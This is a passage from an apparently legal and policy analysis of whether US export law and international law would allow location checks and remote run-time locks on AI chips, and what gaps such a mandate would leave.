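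CSET's September 2026 assessment supports a cautious version of the bill. Feldgoise and colleagues consider it indisputable that AI chips are reaching China illegally, though nobody knows how many. The June text would allow the trial period they recommend before BIS settles on a method.

They also recommend that one organisation, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, know where each chip is supposed to be and remain responsible for checking it, even after several resales. The June text leaves this optional. Without such an organisation, a chip could be resold three times and then stop responding, and BIS might not know whom to ask. An independent operator for the servers would also avoid a conflict of interest, since Nvidia would otherwise be reporting on its own customers.

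How well location checks work depends heavily on geography. Over fibre, a reply within 5 milliseconds places a chip no more than about 500 kilometres from the landmark. That is enough to distinguish Norway from China, but not Hanoi from the Chinese city of Nanning, which is only about 320 kilometres away. Ruling out Nanning would require a reply within about 3 milliseconds, and a slow local network could easily make a chip that really is in Hanoi miss that limit. BIS could add landmarks and tighten the limits, or send inspectors, but either would add to the cost.

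Critics also fear that a security mechanism would itself create a weakness. In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that back doors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers. He recalled the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the Clinton administration promoted in 1993 and abandoned after researchers found flaws in it.

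This is a much stronger argument against locks than against location checks. An attacker who stole the key for a location check could fake a chip's position, but one who gained control of run-time authorisations might shut down data centres in many countries at once. Location software still adds code that attackers could exploit, and it reveals where valuable hardware is. The drafters accepted some of this risk. The July 2025 draft would not have directed Commerce to require anything that might "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but the wording in the June text is "meaningfully undermine".

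### China's reaction to the H20

China reacted to chip tracking before anyone had required it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

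Washington had agreed about two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to pause work on it. The Chip Security Act was then less than three months old and had not passed a committee, so the proposal alone gave Beijing a reason to object to an ordinary chip.

Fear of remote control may not have been China's main reason. China wanted its companies to buy domestic processors, and it later restricted H200 purchases for the same purpose. Still, the fear had some basis, because the May 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips worked. House members removed that study, but China has continued to object. When Senate leaders moved to put the three measures in the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat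 to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

China is an unusual buyer because the tracking is meant to keep chips out of China. A cloud company in Oslo or Kuala Lumpur has less to fear from a location check, and fewer alternatives if it wants the fastest chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement will give an early indication of how such companies respond. Some may accept it to keep their supply of chips, while others may ask AMD for chips without the software or, in Malaysia, reconsider Huawei's.

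## What courts and international law would allow

The most important American ruling on how much ECRA lets BIS do came from a textile company's lawsuit. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel Textile, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, on the Entity List with ten other Chinese companies. The department linked them to the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, and accused Changji of using forced labour. Changji disputed this and petitioned the department, which kept it on the list. Changji and its parent company sued.

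The companies argued from the structure of ECRA that BIS could list an arms smuggler but not a mill that used forced labour. The statute tells the commerce secretary to list foreign parties that threaten the United States "pursuant to" one paragraph of its policy section. That paragraph covers weapons, terrorism, dangerous military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure, while human rights appear in a separate paragraph.

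The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the catch-all power to take other lawful action necessary to carry out ECRA. He reasoned that listing human-rights abusers helps to carry out the statute, because protecting human rights is one of the purposes Congress gave for export controls, and that Congress had not forbidden it. The companies' lawyers had also conceded that the secretary could probably create a separate list of abusers, which made it hard to argue that using the existing list was illegal.

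Congress was then considering a bill to add human rights abuses to the paragraph on listing. The companies argued that the bill would be pointless if BIS could already list them on that ground. The court answered that the bill would settle the dispute and require BIS to do what had been optional, and that an unpassed bill is not law. Opponents of a location-check rule could make the same argument by citing the Chip Security Act, and this court would probably reject it for the same reasons.

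The companies had asked for a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that they were unlikely to win. Other appeals courts could read the catch-all more narrowly.

### Why most challenges fail early

Companies that think a federal agency has broken the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A court can then set aside a decision that goes beyond the agency's statute, lacks evidence or lacks a proper explanation. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code removes this kind of review, with narrow exceptions, for what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Export Administration Act of 1979 already had such an exemption, and was the only major export control statute that did, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

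A company can still claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, which is Latin for "beyond its powers". It has to show that:

- Congress has not expressly ruled out all review by the courts;
- the company has no other way to get its claim reviewed;
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

FedEx tested these conditions in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2022, eleven days before *Changji*. BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on the Entity List. BIS said FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if the name matched the list exactly. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that BIS could not hold a carrier liable for unknowingly helping with a violation.

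The government accepted that FedEx met the first two conditions, but FedEx lost on the last one. The court held that the agency must have openly violated a limit set by Congress, and that an ordinary misreading of a statute is not enough. It added that courts owe the executive extra deference on national security and foreign policy. The court called an ultra vires claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and the Supreme Court adopted the phrase in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

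If BIS licensed the Munich company's sales to Malaysia only on condition that its accelerators had a working location check, and the company sued, it would have to identify a provision in which Congress had forbidden that condition. But Congress explicitly let BIS put conditions on licences, including conditions on foreigners. Showing that BIS had broken its own regulations would probably not help either, because the D.C. Circuit doubted in *Changji* that such a breach can support an ultra vires claim. The company would have a stronger argument if BIS ordered the check directly, since ECRA does not mention product design.

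Companies can do better in court under other statutes. The drone maker DJI challenged its place on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, which Congress created in a separate law. DJI argued that the department lacked evidence and had not adequately explained its decision. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, decided on 14 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit reversed part of the ruling against DJI and sent the case back. Changji could not have sought review of its Entity List entry on the grounds DJI raised.

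### Penalties and constitutional claims

A company has a better chance of a full hearing if it breaks the rule and contests the penalty. Under the U.S. Code, BIS can impose a civil penalty only after offering a hearing on the record before the agency. It is less certain that a court can then apply the APA's usual standards. Congress wrote that penalties for violating the anti-boycott part of the statute "shall be subject to judicial review", but it left those words out of the section on ordinary export penalties. Government lawyers could argue that the omission was deliberate. But courts generally presume that people can challenge a penalty, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed one against Iran Air under the APA in 1993, when the older statute was in force.

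A criminal case would still reach a court, where the defendant could argue that BIS had gone beyond ECRA. But few companies would choose this route, and Seagate settled for $300 million instead. The Munich company would risk a fine of twice the value of its sales, and perhaps a denial order, for the chance to argue about jurisdiction.

A company could also argue that ECRA is unconstitutional because it gives BIS so much discretion that Congress has unlawfully handed over its own power. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on that ground since 1935, and it rejected such a challenge to a telephone subsidy scheme in 2025. An American company that suffered heavy losses could claim compensation for a "taking" of its property, though it would still have to obey the rule. Constitutional claims would be harder still for foreign companies, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign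 organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

Congress kept a political check by requiring the president to tell two committees in advance about any proposed change to the EAR and explain the reason for it.

### The case for a narrower reading

Critics of the direct product rule have a serious legal argument, even if few companies could get a court to decide it. ECRA gives the president power over "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Critics read this phrase as letting the executive regulate only goods that US law already covered, so BIS could not bring more goods under US law by writing a wider rule. On this reading, BIS had no power over the Munich chip when it left the factory in Taiwan. Government lawyers relied on almost the same phrase in 1982, but no American court ruled on it.

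The government can point to the rest of the sentence, which covers reexports and in-country transfers "by foreign persons", both of which happen abroad by definition. The direct product rule was also nearly sixty years old when Congress passed ECRA, and Congress kept the existing regulations in force. In 2024 Congress wrote its own direct product rule, the No Technology for Terror Act, which appears as a note in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It makes foreign goods bound for Iran subject to the EAR if they meet product and plant tests very similar to those BIS uses.

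Neither piece of history quite covers AI chips. Congress preserved the regulations in effect on 13 August 2018, before BIS wrote the Huawei and AI chip versions. The Iran law applies to one country, has exceptions for food and medicine, and expires after seven years. Critics could say the Iran law shows that when Congress wants to control foreign goods, it says so explicitly and sets limits. The government still has the better argument, because Congress plainly knew of the method and has never objected to it.

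Critics also rely on ECRA's policy section, which provides that unilateral export controls "should be limited" to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. The section also requires the government to consider how controls affect American technological leadership, and to apply what it learns when imposing them. A worldwide rule that only the United States wanted would be hard to reconcile with either provision.

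The government would reply that "should" expresses a preference, and that keeping advanced chips from China's military is about as specific as a security interest can be. The same section states that unilateral controls work poorly on goods widely available from foreign sources. That is a weak objection to controls on advanced AI chips, since nearly every factory that can make them depends on American tools, though it is a good objection to controls on disk drives.

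Paragraph 11 has the strictest wording in the section. Under it, the government may use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Because this is phrased as a command, it is the closest thing in ECRA to the clear prohibition that an ultra vires claim needs. But those objectives include matters as different as human rights, military cooperation with NATO and the screening of foreign investment. Hardly any export control could advance them all, so a court would probably require only that a control be broadly consistent with them.

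Another argument relies on the rule from *Murray v. The Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804) that, when a statute has two possible meanings, an American court should prefer the one that does not violate international law. Critics argue that ECRA can easily be read to reach abroad only as far as international law permits. The government can answer that the rule only resolves ambiguities and that Congress may override international law. In *Changji*, the court also refused to use rules of interpretation to find a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in an unclear text. A company could try to avoid this problem by arguing that the catch-all excludes actions "prohibited by law", and that law includes international law. No court has accepted that reading of ECRA, and the deference in *FedEx* makes it unlikely that the D.C. Circuit would.

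### The Affiliates Rule as a bargaining chip

Finally, critics question Washington's good faith. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which covered companies at least half-owned by listed ones, used a crude test. A firm in which twenty listed companies each held 2.5% would have been covered even if none of them controlled it, while a firm with one dominant listed shareholder at 49% would not. Critics also ask why Washington would suspend a rule it needed for national security in return for China suspending its rare earth controls.

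The events of late 2026 support them. The suspension was due to end on 9 November, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS did not explain the extension in the notice's background section. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presents it as part of the trade truce.

China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US entities on 9 November, for two months, to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Two weeks later it extended the suspension of a near-ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. Unless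 BIS suspends it again, the Affiliates Rule will take effect in January, at about the same time as the Chinese controls are due to return.

The government's best reply is that access to these metals is a security interest. American weapons makers and chip companies need them, so a president could reasonably decide that a steady supply mattered more than closing a gap in the Entity List for a year. ECRA also allows controls for foreign policy reasons, and foreign policy involves bargaining. American judges rarely question a president's stated security reasons, so the reply would probably succeed in the United States.

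AI chip controls would be harder to defend this way if the government kept bargaining over them too, as it did with the fee for H200 sales. If Washington offered to drop a location-check requirement for a country that bought more American soybeans, a court or trade panel would have good reason to doubt that the United States needed the checks for security.

### Controls on products and on named customers

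The critics' objections are strongest against the Entity List versions of the direct product rule, which cover almost anything a listed company might buy. Under these, a French factory could need a US licence to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese computer maker if it contained a cheap chip from a factory with American tools. BIS doesn't consider the vacuum cleaner dangerous, and anyone else in China could buy it. The security argument therefore depends entirely on the customer, and it gets weaker as BIS lists more ordinary commercial companies.

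Critics accept controls on specific sensitive products much more readily, even when the controls apply to many buyers. This helps BIS because the AI chip version of the rule covers only products that exceed published performance thresholds, and BIS can explain why those chips matter to military and intelligence work. A government that identifies a dangerous product in advance also seems less likely to be using security as a pretext.

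A worldwide feature mandate would lose part of this advantage. The product would still be sensitive, but BIS would have to explain why a Norwegian weather service needed a location check when it does not currently require a licence for the sale. Its best explanation would be the risk of resale, as it was for the five countries added in November 2026. To include Norway, BIS would need evidence that smugglers were moving there, or a good argument that they would once the other routes closed.

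### What recent Supreme Court decisions change

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts now decide for themselves what such a statute means. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, considers this a particular concern for agencies that depend on broad terms. BIS cites "national security" for many of its Entity List decisions, and Moloney argues that the term's scope keeps growing without a clear justification.

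*Loper Bright* probably has little direct effect on ECRA. The decision rests on the APA's section on judicial review, one of the sections that ECRA makes inapplicable. The D.C. Circuit had also described ultra vires review as more favourable to agencies than *Chevron*, so that standard survives the end of *Chevron*. The separate tradition of deference on national security survives too. *Loper Bright* would matter more in a penalty case if the court applied the APA, because a judge could then decide independently whether a chip made in Taiwan was "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States".

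The Supreme Court's decision on emergency powers in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) is a closer comparison. President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 to put tariffs on imports from almost every country. The statute lets a president "regulate" imports and exports during a declared emergency. On 20 February, six of the nine justices held that this does not include the power to impose tariffs.

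The six justices in the majority agreed on the result but only partly on the reasons. All six relied on the ordinary meaning of the text. They reasoned that Congress lists many powers in IEEPA without mentioning tariffs, and that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts and two others also applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for an action of great economic and political importance. The other three thought the doctrine unnecessary.

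Opponents of a chip mandate could use several parts of this reasoning. Roberts considered it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and likewise no president has used export law to put a tracking feature in every advanced chip. He also rejected the government's proposal to exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, at least for tariffs. The majority's question about missing powers is awkward for BIS, because Congress listed sixteen powers in section 4813 of the U.S. Code, *Additional authorities*, without mentioning chip design.

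But the comparison fails in important ways. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, and Roberts left open what would happen with "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Licensing exports is the main purpose of ECRA, whereas IEEPA does not mention tariffs. Section 4813 also ends with a catch-all that the D.C. Circuit has read broadly. The amounts also differ, since the government had boasted that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion, while a location check might add a modest cost to each chip.

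The procedure may matter most. The importers who won had sued in the Court of International Trade, which has jurisdiction over tariff disputes, so the justices could decide the best reading of the statute. A chip company challenging BIS would have to show that the agency had broken a clear and mandatory prohibition, a test the justices did not apply to the tariffs, before it could benefit much from *Learning Resources*.

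The decision also leaves the government IEEPA as a fallback. Before 2018, presidents used it to keep the EAR in force whenever the export statute lapsed. The Supreme Court did not question the use of IEEPA to block trade, and a president could declare an emergency and restrict chip exports under it. A challenger could still use Roberts's argument about clear permission. IEEPA also has its own wording about people and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", so the dispute over foreign-made chips would continue under that statute.

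### When a country may regulate conduct abroad

International lawyers recognise only certain grounds on which a country may regulate what happens abroad. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, lists them in its *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018). The table applies them to two sales of the Munich company's chip, both shipped from Taiwan.

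| Ground | Sale to a supplier of China's military | Sale to a Norwegian weather service |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct in US territory | No | No |
| Substantial effects in the United States | Arguable, but indirect | Very weak |
| Conduct of US nationals | No | No |
| Harm to US nationals abroad | Very weak | No |
| Threats to US security (the protective principle) | Strong | Weak, unless resale is likely |
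| Crimes of universal concern, such as piracy | No | No |

The government relies mainly on the protective principle, which the Dutch court accepted in 1982 for genuine security threats. The usual examples are spying, forging a country's currency and lying to its consular officials, which all target the state itself or functions that only a state performs. A German company that sells computing power to Norwegian meteorologists is not targeting the United States in either way.

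Washington would have to argue that smugglers will buy wherever chips are untraceable, so a rule that exempts Norway would not work. This argument is reasonable for a light measure such as a location check, but less convincing for run-time authorisation, which would give the United States power over Norwegian computers long after the risk of smuggling had passed. Norway's consent would remove the difficulty, because a government can agree to rules that other states could not impose on it.

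### The GATT security exception

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, prohibits most export restrictions other than taxes. Its members wrote the rules mainly with trade across each country's own borders in mind, so the United States could argue that the GATT does not cover a licence requirement for a chip shipped from Taiwan to Norway. Norway would probably answer that the United States is imposing the restriction, wherever the chip is shipped from.

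The United States could also invoke Article XXI, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The circumstances it lists include trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms or in other goods to supply a military, and war or other emergencies in international relations. The United States has long argued that only the country invoking the exception can judge whether it applies.

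A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rejected that view in 2019. Ukraine had challenged Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia, which Russia defended on security grounds. The panel held that it had the power to decide whether an emergency existed. It would largely let Russia define its security interests, but Russia had to act in good faith and could not escape its obligations by relabelling a trade interest as a security one. The measures also had to have some plausible connection to those interests. Russia won because relations between the two countries had plainly broken down after 2014.

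Controls on chips bound for China's military would have a good chance of passing this test, since the exception covers goods that supply a military even indirectly. A challenge from Norway would be harder for the United States to defeat, because Norway is an American ally and a panel would not easily find an emergency between the two countries. Washington would have to rely on its relations with China and show that smuggling plausibly links them to the controls on Norway. Norway could then cite evidence of commercial motives, such as the November 2026 exclusion for companies with American parents. If BIS exempted the same companies from location checks, a panel might well question whether the checks were meant to protect security or American cloud providers.

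### Why no ruling would bind Washington

Norway has won a case of this kind, over American tariffs on steel and aluminium. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled for Norway, Switzerland, China and Turkey, and rejected the American security defence because they found no emergency serious enough for it to apply. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed the following month. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely.

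The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua brought a case against it, but some older commercial treaties still give consent for disputes that arise under them. Iran used a 1955 treaty to bring American sanctions before the court in 2018, and the United States responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty. US treaties with Germany and the Netherlands from the same decade also refer disputes to the court. But these treaties have security exceptions, and a government that won would have to ask the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, to enforce the judgment.

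A foreign government generally cannot sue the United States in American courts unless the United States consents. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it also barred companies and other private parties from using them to challenge a federal agency.

A WTO panel ruling against the US could still have practical effects. Since 2021, EU law has let the European Commission impose countermeasures when the EU wins before a panel and the other side appeals to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. If the EU won a case over location checks and the US appealed, the EU could put tariffs on American goods or restrict American services. The US could keep the mandate, but doing so would cost American exporters money.

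## A model mandate tested step by step

BIS has never required a lock on every AI chip that leaves the United States or crosses a border abroad. The rule below would do so. It is the author's own construction for testing the law, and no government has proposed it:

> No person may export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country any processor in ECCN 3A090, to any destination, unless the processor stops working without a valid run-time authorisation. Each authorisation lasts 30 days. No person may issue one for a processor outside the United States without permission from BIS.

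The rule applies only to processors because ECCN 3A090 has also covered high-bandwidth memory since December 2024, and memory does no computing on its own.

Existing US law would support some parts of this rule better than others:

| Step | Does existing law suffice? |
|---|---|
| Claiming the chip | Yes, if its maker used the specified US technology, software or equipment |
| Requiring a licence for every country | Probably, but BIS would have to restore a requirement it has just rescinded |
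| Making the lock a condition of the licence | Probably |
| Ordering designers to build the lock | Doubtful |
| Refusing renewals sent from the United States | Yes, wherever the chip itself needs a licence |
| Refusing renewals issued abroad | Doubtful |
| Covering chips used in the United States, or installed abroad without a lock | Missing |

### A licence for every country

The direct product rule for AI chips already applies to any destination, so BIS has the jurisdiction it needs. It would still have to add a licence requirement, because chips for a Norwegian company's own use in Norway currently need no licence.

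BIS included a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, and ECRA does not confine licences to hostile countries. But BIS never enforced the rule, so no court had to decide whether it was lawful. The rule is good evidence that government lawyers thought they could defend such a requirement, but weaker evidence that a judge would accept it.

BIS would probably not want to review every sale to every country. It could create a licence exception for chips with a working lock and refuse individual licences for the rest. Exporters would then have little paperwork for locked chips and would be unable to sell unlocked ones abroad.

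### Power over exports and power over design

BIS's lawyers would start by arguing that if BIS may stop every shipment of a chip to Malaysia, it may also allow only the shipments it considers safe. A lock is one reason to consider a shipment safe, and Congress explicitly allowed conditions on licences.

They could add that BIS already makes permission depend on technical properties. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), for example, controls high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. BIS offers a licence exception for memory below 3.3, so a manufacturer can design its product to qualify. The exception also comes with continuing duties to keep track of the product. If an exporter sends memory to certain packaging plants in China, it must count the units that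 come back inside finished chips and report any unexplained discrepancy of more than 1% within 60 days.

Opponents would reply that memory speed is a property of a product, whereas a lock lets someone else control the product after the sale. ECRA regulates exports, reexports and transfers, and a chip that has sat in the same rack in Oslo for two years is not undergoing any of these.

They could also point out that Congress has passed specific laws when it wanted to control the design of electronics. In 1962 it authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require that television sets be able to receive every channel. In 1992 it required digital audio recorders to limit repeated copying.

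The FCC once tried to require a feature without such a law. It ordered makers of digital television receivers to include technology that would restrict the redistribution of programmes carrying a signal called the "broadcast flag". The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), holding that the FCC's general power over broadcasting did not cover what a receiver did after the broadcast was over. A chip owner could argue that BIS's power likewise ends once the chip has been exported.

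The comparison helps opponents less than it first appears to, because BIS can license chip exports, whereas the FCC had no power to license television sales. The challengers in 2005 could also seek ordinary judicial review, which ECRA mostly rules out.

BIS would be on the safest legal ground where it already has a reason to require a licence, such as the risk that chips sold in Malaysia will end up in China. In Norway, it would be creating the licence requirement mainly to attach the lock, and a judge might well see that as a design mandate in the form of an export control. A direct order to build the lock, based only on the catch-all power, would be even harder to defend.

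### Whether a renewal is an export

The third sentence of the model rule depends on a problem BIS addressed for other reasons. Companies often sell engineering software with keys that expire. A customer added to the Entity List may already have the program and need only a new key to keep using it.

The December 2024 rule dealt with such keys in section 734.19(b), which covers keys that give access to software or hardware and keys that renew an existing right to use them. If the hardware needs a licence for a destination or customer, the key needs the same level of permission. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* reads the change the same way. BIS presented the change as a clarification of existing law.

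A run-time authorisation fits this description closely. If Nvidia signed one in California and sent it to a data centre in Malaysia, it would be exporting a key. A Malaysian company's chip needs a US licence, so renewing its authorisation would need permission too. If BIS refused, the chip would stop working within 30 days.

By default, though, the licence for a chip also covers its keys until the licence expires. Export licences usually last four years, so BIS would have approved about 48 monthly renewals in advance. To decide on each renewal separately, it would have to exclude the keys from the original licence or require separate permission for them. BIS provided for both options in its explanation of the rule.

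A Norwegian company's renewals need no licence at present because its chips need none. If BIS later imposes a licence requirement on the chips, the next renewal is subject to it, even if the company has not moved or resold anything. BIS gave the example of a customer that is added to the Entity List after buying the hardware. Unlike an ordinary chip, a locked chip would give BIS something to license even when it stays where it is, because it would need a new export from California every month.

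If BIS lifted a country's licence requirement, it would lose its power to refuse renewals there unless another requirement applied.

#### Slower chips and foreign servers

Section 734.19(b) does not apply to keys that unlock "dormant functionality", such as extra features on a machine that the customer is already using. A chip that stops completely without an authorisation seems to fall outside this exclusion. It is less clear whether a chip that only slows down does too, since its owner has a working product and needs the key to make it faster. This is a legal reason to require a full stop, even though allies would find a slowdown easier to accept. BIS asked for comments on whether it should regulate other kinds of keys and access controls, so it could settle the point with an amendment.

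Renewals issued abroad are the larger problem. If the Munich company signed authorisations on a local server and sent them to Malaysia, no key would leave the United States. BIS would first have to show that the key was subject to the EAR. Section 734.19(b) covers how to classify a key, but not when a foreign key comes under US law.

The key's classification is uncertain. The text of the regulation puts a hardware key in the same ECCN as the hardware, but BIS's explanation puts it in the matching entry for software. The direct product rule for AI chips covers chips, computers, boards and technology, so a key that counts as software might fall outside it. BIS could argue that the key came under US law in another way, for example because it contained American software. The Munich company could answer that the key was a short signed message produced by a German server and contained nothing American.

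BIS could avoid the argument by requiring, as a condition of the original chip licence, that the signing key stay in the United States. That would be legally clearer, but it is also the arrangement a European government would object to most strongly.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department has already used export law to cut off a technology in use around the world. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch".

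The government worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that a tester had found only a narrow weakness, which exposed minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Commerce exempted some trusted users of Mythos on 26 June. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

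Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately. According to the legal website Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted people who merely used a model.

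Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the department cited. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision is an obvious basis for refusing a Canadian accountant access to a model.

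The department also had to treat access to a model as an export, which contradicted BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. A company may give a foreigner in the United States a compiled program without making a "deemed export", even though an expert might reconstruct some of the source code from it. A person who sends questions to Fable sees even less of how it works. The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of Fable's replies. But sharing a compiled program also makes some reconstruction possible, and the law still doesn't treat it as a deemed export.

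In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed ECRA's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies when it issued the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

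A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, partly on the ground that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left little for a court to stop. The order is therefore strong evidence of how a company will respond to such a letter, but poor evidence of what the law allows. The company was also American, and the department would have had a harder time enforcing the order against a developer in Munich.

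The model rule has a firmer legal basis than this order in two respects. A chip is a physical item on the control list, and sending it abroad is plainly an export or reexport. The published regulations also mention renewal keys, whereas BIS had told the industry for years that the regulations did not cover remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS had also removed the control-list entry for model weights by November 2026.

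A few companies design most of the world's AI chips, so BIS could impose much of the model rule through a few unpublished letters. Once locked chips were in use, BIS could stop data centres across Europe within 30 days by sending one letter to the company that held the signing keys. European governments watched Commerce do something similar to Anthropic's customers in an evening, so they would have good reason to ask for limits on that power before accepting the chips.

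### What the model rule would miss

An export rule does not apply to computing power already inside the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance there and about 15% in China.

Each gap would need a different law:

| Gap | Why export law misses it | Law that could fill it |
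|---|---|---|
| Chips sold and used in the United States | No export, reexport or transfer abroad takes place | A federal chip standards act that covers manufacture, import and sale |
| Chips already installed without a lock | They need no renewals, and many lack the circuits for a lock | A registration and retirement act for American data centres; the host country's law elsewhere |
| An owner of an unlocked chip who makes no further transfer | BIS has no transaction to license | An operating permit act in the United States; the host country's law elsewhere |
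| Chips made without US inputs | They are not subject to the EAR | An import ban, and a sanctions act aimed at foreign buyers |
| Chips made in defiance of US law | The maker already expects BIS to refuse a licence | The same measures, along with penalties for buyers under existing export law |

Congress clearly has the power to pass a chip standards act, since it regulates other products sold across state lines. The motor vehicle safety act of 1966, for example, bars companies from selling or importing new cars that do not meet federal standards. A similar law for chips would carry less legal risk than BIS would face if it stretched ECRA.

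Some other government powers come close. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand priority for its orders and collect information from industry, but gives it no general power to dictate product design. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. Most advanced chips enter the country from Taiwan, so a president might try to admit only locked ones. But a court would have to accept that adjusting imports includes redesigning them, and the Supreme Court's tariff decision has made that harder to argue.

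An operating permit would be more intrusive than a product standard because it would apply for as long as somebody used the chip. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a useful model because it requires a licence to possess or operate a nuclear reactor, as well as to build, import or export one. A similar act for AI chips would have to give American owners notice, reasons and a way to appeal. If officials refused to renew the permit for a data centre in Texas, they would shut down property worth perhaps billions of dollars. The Constitution protects the owner of that property, and BIS's export procedures offer too little protection for such a case.

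Chips already installed are the hardest to deal with, because no software update can add a missing circuit. Gomes treats older hardware as one of the main problems of the transition. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes registering existing AI chips that lack the security hardware, along with the factories and data centres, to stop people stockpiling those chips. Congress could require registration in the United States and set a date for retiring unlocked chips, although it might have to compensate their owners. It could not practically require the same of a company in Norway. BIS could restrict new parts and some software for that company's chips, but the chips would keep working until they wore out.

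A Chinese chip made entirely with Chinese tools and software would be outside the direct product rule, whatever its performance. The government could keep such chips out of American data centres under Executive Order 13873, which addresses foreign threats to American communications and computing. Harvard Law Review considers that order a poor fit for the Anthropic case because its drafters designed it for imports, but these chips would be imports. To discourage a Malaysian data centre from buying them, Congress would need to pass a sanctions law like those it has used to punish foreign companies for trading with Iran.

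### Purpose

#### Diversion to China

ECRA allows controls on items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US national security. A lock that stops smuggled chips from working in China fits this aim well. If the lock held and the key holder noticed that a chip was missing, the smuggler's customer could use it for at most 30 days, or about 15 days on average if chips disappeared at random points in the cycle.

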